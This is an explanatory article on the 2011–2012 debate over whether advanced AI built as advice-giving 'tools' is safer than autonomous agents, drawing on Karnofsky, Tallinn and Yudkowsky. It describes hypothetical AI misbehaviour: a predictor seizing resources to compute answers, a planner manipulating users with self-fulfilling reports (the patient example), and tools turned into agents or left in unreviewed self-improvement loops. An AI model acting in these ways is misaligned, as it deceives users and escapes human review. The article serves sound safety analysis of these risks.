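# Tool AI or agent AGI: whether building only tools is safer if others build agents anyway

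## What "tool" and "agent" mean, and the two questions in dispute

A map program and a self-driving car both take a starting point and a destination, compare possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and pick the best. The map program shows the route to a person, who decides whether to follow it, while the car drives the route itself. In the debate over the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a map program is the standard example of a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Since 2011, people who fear that very capable AI could go badly wrong have argued over whether developers should build it only as a tool, and how much that would help if others built agents anyway.

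The argument began when people repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, for its opinion of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. (SI was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.) Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, reviewed SI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SI's best-known researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, were on SI's side. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported SI from outside, argued with Karnofsky by email in May and June 2011. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) then explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SI. One of his charges was that SI encouraged people to build agents while it ignored tools and so, if it had any effect, made a catastrophe more likely.

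Google Maps is his model of a tool. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change a setting to see another, print the route, or ignore it. Suppose the quickest route takes 40 minutes and passes a school at closing time, while another takes 44. A driver who sees both may well take the slower one. A self-driving car that minimises travel time takes the quicker one, unless its engineers thought of schools beforehand and included them in the score it uses to rank routes. The search is the same in both cases, but the tool lets a person catch a mistake in the score before acting on it. How much this helps depends on the person's attention and ability to read the map.

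In his published emails with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky said that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless somebody connected the two, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Google engineers were already working on a self-driving car at the time.

### The terms

A tool AI is a system that computes and reports answers or plans and leaves every action to people. An agent chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. Karnofsky wrote each as a two-step program, and the two programs differ only in the last step. Neither definition depends on how intelligent the system is, and the same software can often run either way. IBM's quiz machine Watson acted as an agent when it answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*. Karnofsky pointed out that it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score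 beside each.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at or above human level across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers disagree about how capable it must be. By Karnofsky's account, SI had in mind a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, while Tallinn required only human level or better. A later definition causes more confusion because it requires autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) counts a system as full AGI only if it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. "Tool AGI" is a contradiction on that definition, but it wasn't as Karnofsky used the phrase. So a writer who recommends building AGI as a tool and one who recommends building tools instead of AGI may have the same machine in mind. The arguments of 2011 and 2012 only make sense with the older meaning, which leaves autonomy out.

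A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. A self-driving car might lose one point for each minute of travel and a million for a collision, and steer in whatever way it expects will lose the fewest points. As Karnofsky conceded, anyone can fit a utility function to any behaviour. A falling stone, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives one point to whatever the stone does and none to anything else. It is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether a program itself scores how the world turns out and selects its next move to raise that score. Google Maps scores routes but not what the driver does after seeing one.

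Not everyone finds this distinction clear. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a page for an online reading group, thought that Google Maps does have a goal, which is to produce a certain arrangement of pixels, and that a tool may just be a system whose goal similarly leaves out nearly everything else.

SI used the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. In Karnofsky's summary, SI reasoned that an AGI would probably have a utility function and be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit it. Because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, SI expected the result to be the end of humanity or worse unless somebody had designed the function with great care.

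### How much a person hands over

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted advanced systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns. Tallinn passed the scheme on to Karnofsky in May 2011, while Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was still in preparation. An oracle answers the questions a person chooses to ask, such as the quickest way to the station, and leaves the person to act on the answer. A genie carries out an order, such as driving the person to the station, but chooses how to do it, then waits for the next order. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as making sure the person never misses an appointment, and also chooses which trips to make and when.

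The boundaries between these kinds of system are not sharp. Bostrom called the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one, according to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Grace's summary of his chapter. For example, "look after my travel this year" is a single command, but it would have the system acting on its own for a year. Either kind could also describe what it will do before doing it, and a person who insisted on approving every such preview would be using the system much like an oracle.

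The scale also doesn't measure power. Grace remarks that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign. One of her readers listed search engines as present-day oracles, industrial robots as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns, although a car that takes a destination, drives there and waits looks more like a genie. Bostrom did not claim that danger rises neatly along the scale, and he thought that each kind could more or less imitate the others. Tallinn had already said in Karnofsky and Tallinn that it was "rather trivial" to turn a question-answering system into a genie or a sovereign by adding a loop of code.

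Tools sit at the low end next to oracles, and writers disagree about whether the two are the same thing. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of his map-like AGI as a form of oracle. A year later he distinguished the two. He wrote that the oracles in SI's discussions had utility functions, and that their builders hoped either to confine them in a box or to make them want to be helpful, while his tool had no wants at all. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats an oracle as something to confine, with no physical manipulators and only text messages for communicating with people. Bostrom allowed for both kinds of oracle. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a type of genie. In all these usages an oracle only answers questions, whether or not it has a goal of its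 own.

A system can also act on its own without pursuing goals. Grace proposed placing systems on two axes, how far they pursue goals and how much say people keep in what they do. She imagined an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate, engaging science books. Nobody directs it from hour to hour, and it does this without trying to bring anything about.

### Generality and autonomy

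Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person's approval. A system can have either, both or neither.

| | Leaves action to people | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A route planner | A bot that bids in auctions |
| General | A small language model that answers questions | A human employee; a general agent |

The bidding bot and the small language model come from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay. He treats intelligence, meaning competence at a task, as a third property that varies separately. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A general agent is one that can act across most domains, without built-in limits on its scope. Aguirre's early 2025 table of system types in *Keep the Future Human* listed no current example of full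 AGI. Weaker general agents, built on language models, have since become ordinary products.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed this fourteen years earlier. Karnofsky wrote in June 2011 that the AI that SI feared had to be self-improving and "all-domain" and "autonomous/acting", with the word "and" in capitals. Tallinn doubted that a system could be fully general and still be a tool. He suspected that Karnofsky's map-like AGI was safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise, he suspected, it was really an oracle, and seemed safe because the two of them kept picturing it working on a narrow problem.

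The distinction between autonomy and generality matters in practice because a rule against autonomy would prohibit the bidding bot but permit a superhuman general adviser, while a rule against generality would do the reverse.

### Is the tool safer, and is the policy safer?

The dispute involves two questions, and people on both sides have shifted from one to the other. The first is whether a system with a given level of ability is safer if it reports its plans than if it carries them out. The second is whether a tool-only policy lowers the total risk when others remain free to build agents. A tool-only policy is a decision by one developer, or a legal requirement for all developers, to build tools and no general agents.

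A small example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. A careful lab can run its system as a tool, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or as an agent, with a 10% chance. A less careful rival can build an agent with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the two labs' risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is the product of the chances of avoiding each. So if the rival builds its agent regardless, the tool-only policy leaves a total risk of 1 − 0.99 × 0.70, or about 31%.

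| What the rival does | Total risk if the careful lab builds an agent | Total risk if the careful lab builds only tools |
|---|---|---|
| Launches its agent unless the careful lab's agent prevents it | 10% | 31% |
| Launches its agent either way | 37% | 31% |
| Launches either way, and uses the tool work to build sooner and less carefully (rival's risk rises to 40%) | 37% | 41% |
| Launches either way, and uses the tools to build more safely (rival's risk falls to 5%) | 37% | 6% |

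In every row the tool is ten times safer than the agent, so the answer to the question about the machine is always yes. The answer to the question about the policy is no in the top row and in the row where the rival benefits from the tool work. If *t* and *a* are the careful lab's risks with a tool and with an agent, and *r*ₜ and *r*ₐ are the rival's risks in each case, the tool-only policy is safer when (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*ₜ) is greater than (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*ₐ). Comparing *t* with *a* answers the question about the machine, but the answer about the policy also depends on *r*ₜ and *r*ₐ.

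Much of the dispute is about which row best describes the world. SI hoped for something like the top row, in which a safe agent arrives first. Karnofsky expected a tool-AGI to help people think through the problem of Friendliness and test their ideas, which is the hope in the bottom row. The row above that matches the argument that other, well-resourced programmers will build general agents once work on tools has made it easier. Grace records the simplest form of this worry, from some commenters on Karnofsky's essay, that only one AI needs to be agent-like for there to be a problem.

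### Three courses of action

A safety organisation that takes all this seriously can try to build a safe agent before anyone builds an unsafe one, which was SI's plan. As Karnofsky describes it, whoever developed a theory of Friendliness could build the AGI directly, or could spread the theory so that other teams were more likely to build a Friendly one. In his post *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky gave a reason for preferring an agent to an oracle. People who consult an oracle would wield powers that no human could have invented, with only human judgement about what might follow, whereas a Friendly AI that acts in the world manages the consequences itself. The plan requires a correct theory and a safe agent built before any unsafe one.

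The organisation can instead build only tools and persuade others to do the same. The Oxford paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues, for the related case of oracles, that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. They might still disagree about what to ask it. This approach lowers the total risk only if the rest of the world behaves reasonably well.

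The remaining option is to try to stop anyone from building general agents. Few people supported this in 2012. The Oxford paper considered trying to prevent general AI altogether, but judged that the world was unlikely to back off from AI research or accept the draconian checks required, so trying would have a "tiny but real effect". In the 2014 reading group, one reader asked whether there was any better answer than a treaty against moving from tools to agents, and another replied that the period of tool AI might last only ten years or so anyway. Aguirre took up the idea in earnest in 2025 and combined it with building tools. He proposed that governments cap the computing power that goes into AI and that developers focus on tools that stay under human control.

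These courses compete for money and staff more than they contradict each other. Karnofsky thought that experiments with tools might eventually lead to a safe agent. Someone convinced that one lab's restraint achieves nothing can still try to restrain the other builders or race them, and the failure of a lone tool-only policy is as much a reason for the first as for the second. Karnofsky leaned toward restraining other builders. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent to gain power would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the appropriate remedy was security measures to prevent the launch.

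## Karnofsky's case for building tools, 2011–2012

Karnofsky took the dangers of AI seriously well before he criticised SI. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published his opinion that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think SI was a good place for a donor's money. In an interview with SI's staff in early 2011, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously good if somebody could build it first, but he doubted that SI's work would help. The staff mentioned Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

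Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and published a transcript. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei wasn't sure the comparison fitted. He said there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what SI imagined that trying to defuse it was the most likely way to set it off.

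Karnofsky then raised the idea that became tool AI. If a computer can predict what the world would look like after various actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a powerful enough machine might turn the planet into computing hardware to get its answer.

Two days later, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic in an email. Once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, the computers overtook them practically overnight. They did so by running procedures that humans already understood, but faster and more reliably, and without having to rewrite their own code. If people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, he thought, a machine could overtake them at prediction in the same way. A later essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*,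 traces the idea of tool AI to this exchange.

### The "Google Maps AGI", line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote his idea out as a short program. In simplified form it runs like this:

```
SCORE = a scoring rule built from what the user asks for
for each ACTION on the list:
    OUTCOME = PREDICT(ACTION, DATA)
    if SCORE(OUTCOME) is the highest yet, keep this ACTION as BEST
REPORT(BEST)
```

Suppose a health minister asks the program how to reduce deaths from malaria. The first line turns the request into a rule that gives more points for fewer deaths. Karnofsky wanted this step to interpret a speaker's meaning about as well as a person would. The program then goes through a fixed list of actions, which might include handing out bed nets, spraying houses and draining wetlands. For each one, the prediction function uses a fixed set of data, larger than any human could process, to predict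 the result. If it predicts 900 deaths next year with nets, 700 with spraying and 400 with drainage, drainage scores highest and the program keeps it as the best action.

The last line reports the result, and Karnofsky wanted the report to contain much more than "drain the wetlands". He imagined an interface like a route map, which would break the plan into parts and show what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. The minister might see that three villages lose their fishing in the second year, add the villages to the request, and run the program again. An agent would have the same first four lines, but its last line would carry out the plan, in this case by sending out the excavators.

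Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of people and computers in 2011. He expected programmers to create it by learning how the human brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, Tallinn picked the prediction function. Yudkowsky later objected that the program's other parts were unexplained too.

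### Why Tallinn distrusted the predictor

Tallinn thought the word "predict" was too broad. Even a system that only answers questions might have an implicit goal, such as making its answer as likely as possible to be true, and nearly every AI program contains parts that maximise something. As a test, he suggested that anyone who believed they had designed a safe oracle ask it a really hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running, and then explain what guarantees that its search for the answer does no harm. The explanation has to hold even if the machine knows the laws of physics better than its designer does.

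By June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had agreed, for the sake of argument, to treat the Google Maps AGI as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. Tallinn then called the prediction function "a rug" that hid every potential problem. He argued that if the whole system was an AGI and all its unusual ability was in that one function, anything dangerous about an AGI had to be there too.

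Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that to compare several actions, a program must be able to estimate what each would do without doing it. People do this all the time. A novelist, for example, can work out how a burglary would go without committing one. Karnofsky pictured the estimating step as a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction. Computers already evaluated complicated formulas every day without interfering in the world.

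This is a good answer to the fear that the program will carry out whatever it is considering, but it doesn't settle what the program might do to improve its estimate. People who badly need a good forecast consult experts, run trials and buy more computers. Karnofsky's program could do little of that kind, because it had a fixed set of data and used its existing hardware. So Tallinn's worry is strongest if a predictor with those limits couldn't be the best in the world at everything, because its owners would then be tempted to loosen the limits.

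A year later, a reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* found an ambiguity in the same function. The function could predict what would happen if people took the action, or what would happen if the program recommended it. These predictions can differ. A back road stays clear if one driver takes it, but it jams if a map program sends everyone that way. The reader argued that the problem remains even if the program only gives advice.

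Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about where such a predictor would come from. SI expected an AI to rewrite its own code repeatedly and become more intelligent each time. Karnofsky accepted that a chess program could in theory teach itself by trial and error, because programmers know the rules of chess and can simulate games exactly. But nobody has an exact simulation of the world in which a program could learn general intelligence. He argued that people would need to understand intelligence well enough to build the Google Maps AGI directly before they could tell a program which changes to itself were improvements. He added that humans had written the algorithms behind most superhuman software. That was fair in 2011, but it stopped being true of the leading AI systems once developers began training them on huge amounts of data.

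Tallinn expected a long, messy software project in which developers would use early versions of the AGI to help write later ones. He also thought the human brain left plenty of room for improvement, since evolution had produced human thinking only recently, from awkward materials, and had selected for gene survival rather than for good thinking. Karnofsky conceded a "substantial probability" that an AGI could improve its own method of prediction. But he expected its owners to ask it for suggestions and read them before changing anything.

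### Three claims joined by "and"

On 24 June Tallinn tried to reduce Karnofsky's position to its essentials. Barring disasters such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that

- the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI,
- it would have no side effects, such as seizing extra resources or giving manipulative answers, and
- nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind.

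Someone who believed all this would see little value in SI's work. Tallinn put the probability that all of it was true below 10% just because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after considering the other evidence. Karnofsky replied that these beliefs weren't exactly his position but might be close enough for the time being.

If the three claims are independent, the chance that all are true is the product of their separate chances. At 90% each, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

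| Chance of each claim | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 99% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 46% | 10% |
| 22% | 1% |

The table assumes the three claims are independent, which is convenient but may not be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much they tend to be true or false together. Still, the table is a problem for both men. To be 99% sure of all three claims, Karnofsky would have needed about 99.7% confidence in each, which is a lot for a forecast about a machine nobody knows how to build. Tallinn couldn't get below 10% just by pointing out that all three claims had to be true, because he also had to think the average claim less likely than not.

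Karnofsky answered that any prediction can be split into any number of claims that must all be true. To him, SI's work was useful only if a long list of questionable claims all turned out to be true. He also clarified that most of the probability he gave to AGI went to the Google Maps kind, but that he thought two other futures were more likely than any sudden arrival of AGI. In one, specialised AI might make SI's work obsolete before AGI arrived. For example, a superhuman AI that did only philosophy could quickly surpass everything SI had written about Friendliness. In the other, the whole framework might be wrong, and the conversation would seem silly in 50 years.

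Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about the burden of proof. Tallinn thought there was at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, and that its arrival would be irreversible. He therefore thought even a modest chance that Karnofsky was wrong justified SI's work, so Karnofsky had to show that the chance was negligible. Karnofsky wanted evidence that SI's particular work would help, so the two could have settled on 73% and still disagreed about whether to donate.

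When Karnofsky published the exchange, he concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would use AI, and much less about computer science, according to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. Tallinn had already told him that this diagnosis didn't matter much, because the concrete disagreement they had found about a probability was enough to explain why they valued SI so differently.

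### A Friendly AGI that 100 experts have checked

Karnofsky had previously argued mostly that SI's work would be irrelevant. In his May 2012 essay, which Amodei read in draft, he argued that it could also do harm. For his first objection, he assumed that SI had achieved nearly everything it hoped for. It had built an AGI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophe at more than 90% if SI then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world.

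Karnofsky began with a comparison to cryptography that he took from Wei Dai, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or find that their formal definition of "secure" left something out. He thought an AGI could fail in further ways. Its programmers might write down exactly the values they had in mind, but those values might prove disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the values might be fine but the AGI's picture of the world faulty, and the fault might appear only after the AGI had changed a great deal.

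Karnofsky based this case on his belief that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them. If a map program misjudges how long it takes to turn left across traffic, drivers complain and somebody fixes it. SI itself held that even a small error in an AGI's values could be fatal, which would leave nobody to fix it.

Karnofsky did not calculate the 90% risk, and he said he had no tight argument for it. As a rough model, suppose the AGI turns out well only if four things are right: the proof, the definition of safety, the values and the AGI's picture of the world. If each independently has a 56% chance of being right, all four are right about 10% of the time, which matches his figure. So he needed to believe that each part was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even after all the checking. If each had a 90% chance instead, the AGI would turn out well about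 66% of the time. His estimate seems defensible for a theory that nobody has tested, but so does a much lower risk.

An early commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* agreed that Friendliness was hard, but thought that not trying was even worse, because the result would then almost certainly be unfriendly. This is a strong reply if the only choice is between a careful agent and a careless one. Karnofsky's first objection therefore needs his second, which proposes building something other than an agent. Another commenter asked who had ever suggested skipping the tests. Tests on a weaker version would catch some mistakes, but probably not a fault that appears only when the AGI is powerful enough to transform its surroundings. A third commenter thought the easiest way to make an AI that leaves the world in a state worse than extinction was to aim for Friendliness and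 get a sign wrong.

### Reporting the plan instead of executing it

Karnofsky's second objection was that SI had neglected the difference between tools and agents. He described both as two-step programs that first calculate, from the data they already have, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. Programmers can choose either second step whenever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky suspected, without being very confident, that intelligence always works by considering and scoring actions before taking any of them.

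*Tools versus agents*, a post from the same month, gives a simple example. An AI is told to prevent human suffering and finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the score counts only suffering, an agent has no reason to avoid the first plan. A tool would show both plans, and any sane user would reject the first. The tool helps this much only because a one-line description is enough to tell the good plan from the bad one.

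Karnofsky expected the tool to make its reasoning visible. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because the program would have no wants. He also expected it to make experiments safe. Researchers who had written a utility function for a future agent could first ask the tool which plan that function ranked highest, and so discover a monstrous plan before any agent could carry it out. He thought a tool-AGI might help so much with the theory of Friendliness that all earlier writing on it would become obsolete.

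In May 2011, Karnofsky called his Google Maps AGI "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. In his later essay, he claimed that tools are dangerous but much safer than agents, including agents designed with the best theory of Friendliness that anyone could reasonably hope for.

Karnofsky thought that since practically all existing software could run as a tool, people should expect the same of AGI unless someone showed otherwise. He asked which way of building an AGI would let programmers design its utility function by hand but prevent them from replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to report. For example, building an AGI by copying a human brain that nobody understood might rule out a tool, but it would also rule out a hand-designed Friendly utility function.

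Karnofsky couldn't find an answer in the papers SI's supporters sent him. In one of them, Steve Omohundro defined an AI from the start as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. The closest thing to a reply was a passage in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because good answers are rare among the possible ones and finding them takes a powerful search. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that it didn't address the comparison to ordinary software. Yudkowsky was right that a search needs a target, but for Google Maps the target is only a high-scoring route inside the program. Tallinn's question about the prediction function had been whether that kind of target is still enough when the questions are much harder than finding a route.

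### Self-improvement and data collection

Besides the race for power between developers, two objections came up in most of Karnofsky's conversations. The first was that an AGI would almost certainly come about by rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He thought self-improving software sounded powerful but hadn't led to many "explosions" so far. Even if it worked, programmers could put a tool into a loop of self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and left them with a better tool. He also repeated his 2011 argument that software capable of improving itself would probably already be a strong tool-AGI, so its owners could get the benefits without starting the loop.

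The stopping rule is the weakest of these answers. It limits how long the loop runs, but not what the program becomes. After 50 rounds without review, the programmers would be trusting code that they hadn't written or read. They could stop the program after every round to read the changes, as Karnofsky had suggested to Tallinn, but this would be slower and would require them to understand the changes. Karnofsky offered to say more if self-improvement turned out to be an important point of disagreement.

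The second objection was that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is a kind of action. A program comparing malaria plans might need to test a new insecticide in a village. Karnofsky replied that by his definition a tool treats its existing data as fixed. It might have a few simple, safe ways to get more, such as sending a query to Google. For anything else, it would explain what data it needed and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

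Karnofsky added that people could gradually give the tool more freedom. Once a particular kind of request had proved safe, they could drop human review for that kind alone. This is sensible engineering, and it gives programmers the feedback that, in his first objection, he had said was missing. It also makes the tool a little more like an agent each time they drop a review. Karnofsky was happy to reach an agent by such steps, but he opposed launching an all-powerful one based on theory alone.

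### How SI could raise the risk, and what he asked of it

Karnofsky therefore accused SI of raising the risk of a catastrophe. In his view, SI was promoting agents, the more dangerous kind of system, when ordinary software development produced tools.

He thought it far more likely that SI would have no effect. His third objection was that SI's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI that nobody had publicly argued for. He saw a more than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He noted that people hardly separate intelligence from good behaviour in ordinary software. As far as he knew, Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give.

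Karnofsky's argument that SI raised the risk depends on how tools compare with agents and on what other developers would have done without SI. If they would have kept making tools, SI made things worse by promoting agents. If some would have built agents anyway, without any theory of Friendliness, SI's work might have made those agents safer, unless their developers ignored it, as Karnofsky expected.

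Much of the rest of the essay is about SI as an organisation. Karnofsky complained that SI had few impressive endorsements or achievements, that its supporters believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of a year's budget. He asked for a clear public answer to his three objections and promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that SI had officially approved. He also wanted SI to test itself against the outside world, preferably by developing harmless commercial products. When he had suggested speech recognition and translation in the 2011 interview, SI's staff were already worried that useful tools would help other people build agents. They answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission, since they wanted a Friendly AI to come first.

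Karnofsky advised donors who agreed with him not to give to the Singularity Institute (SI). Those determined to reduce the risk of human extinction could put their money in a fund for later grants to organisations in that field. Some SI supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation when the stakes were so high. He rejected this argument and noted that the most prominent people at SI rejected it too.

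Muehlhauser, who had also read a draft, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about SI's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group and said SI was working on both kinds of problem.

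## The reply that a powerful advice-giver is dangerous too, 2012

Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, another SI researcher. He called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" that doesn't modify itself, and he allowed that it might be the right design. But he argued that it sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English. He wrote that telling a machine to suggest things and do nothing was "just more English". A programmer still has to write one set of rules for finding a plan and another for showing it to somebody, and both can go wrong.

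### Why a planner can't check everything

Karnofsky's program went through every action on a list, predicted the result of each and kept the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. To build a map program, he would have started with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method that extends the most promising partial route first. It scores a partial route as

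*f* = *g* + *w* × *h*

where *g* is the time taken so far, *h* is an estimate of the time remaining and *w* is a weight that the programmer chooses. If *w* is 1 and the estimate is never too high, A* always finds the quickest route. A larger *w* usually makes the search faster, but the route it finds may take up to *w* times as long as the quickest.

Suppose a driver can go through either of two towns.

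| | Through Ashton | Through Burford |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to reach the town | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated minutes from there | 30 | 22 |
| True minutes from there | 30 | 24 |
| Score if *w* = 1 | 40 | 42 |
| Score if *w* = 2 | 70 | 64 |

With a weight of 1, the program tries Ashton first and reports the 40-minute route. With a weight of 2, it tries Burford first, finds a 44-minute route and stops, because 44 is lower than Ashton's score of 70. Both versions have the same map and goal and can time any complete route exactly, so their advice differs only because they search differently.

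The Rubik's Cube shows how hard such a search can be. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns does to the cube, but finding the shortest solution is much harder. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that a planner for open-ended problems would never find the best answer, at most a good one. Which one it found would depend partly on its goal and partly on what kind of answer its search could easily reach, so programmers could get the goal exactly right and still not know what kind of plan to expect.

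He also used the cube against Karnofsky's hope of copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. Nobody solves the cube in 20 moves by ordinary thinking; people managed it by studying its structure and writing a new kind of program. So, he argued, a planner that did better than humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. This seems too strong as a general rule, since automated theorem provers have found proofs that people had missed without doing either.

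### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky counted four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained:

- understanding what the user wants,
- modelling the world well enough to predict what an action leads to,
- finding a good plan without trying them all, and
- explaining the plan to the user.

Tallinn had concentrated on prediction. Yudkowsky had most to say about explanation, which Karnofsky had pictured as a display like a route map.

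Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might advise a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the machine has scored by formula. Or an AI planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't verify for themselves even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape, so they would have to take the answer on faith.

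These examples are weaker than they look, because people who can't follow the reasoning can often still test the conclusion, as long as a failed test does little harm. A laboratory can make the protein, examine its shape and try it on cells before any patient takes it, and a chess player can try the move in a practice game. Testing helps much less with a plan that people can try only once, such as releasing an altered mosquito into the wild.

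### The patient who believes the prognosis

One remedy is to make the program's score depend on how well the user understands the plan. But then the program also chooses its words, by predicting how they will affect the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The last report in the table is Bur's, and the other two, including their numbers, are invented for comparison.

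| Report | What the patient does | Chance the disease is gone | Cost | Does the report prove accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Surgery cures 90% of patients" | Has surgery | 90% | $40,000 | Yes |
| "Tablets cure 60% of patients" | Takes the tablets | 60% | $2,000 | Yes |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do" | Ends his life | 100% | $0 | Yes |

The last report scores at least as well as the others in every column. Without the report, surgery would probably have saved the patient, but the prediction comes true because he believes it. A rule requiring accurate reports doesn't exclude this one, because the program checks its accuracy against a future that the report itself brings about.

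Other scoring rules fail in other ways. If the program scores only the final outcome, it may say something false that leads the user to an outcome it rates highly. If it scores the user's happiness, it can get a high score by persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. In each case, the program chooses what to say by predicting how a person will react, so it can end up manipulating people even if nobody designed it to deceive.

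### Does software normally advise?

Karnofsky had argued that AGI would probably arrive as a tool because most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and stability control, factory robots move parts, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that interacts with them, but it is a small part of the total. He wrote that asking a person is usually too burdensome or adds too little.

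He is right about the software, but this is evidence about what developers will build, not about whether a tool is safer. A reader commenting on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* used the same argument in favor of human approval. The reader argued that if it is hard for AGIs to produce plans that people like, and easy for people to tell whether they like a plan, then human approval adds a lot and is worth requiring.

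Yudkowsky also defended SI against the charge that it had neglected tool AI. He pointed out that the AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good hadn't thought tools were the obvious solution, and that the leading textbook discussed the dangers of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. Karnofsky accepted that SI couldn't answer every possible critique, but he thought it should have anticipated the stronger ones.

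### The same specialists for both

Karnofsky's essay seemed to imply that specialists in Friendly AI would have little to do if the world built tools. Yudkowsky compared this to saying that someone who improves an orange company's sales couldn't do the same for a banana company. He argued that a tool and an agent both need a model of the world, a way to locate the user in it, and someone who can read the mathematics and predict what the system will do when it runs. "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides," he wrote. If the tool never modified itself, the team could skip one part of the work.

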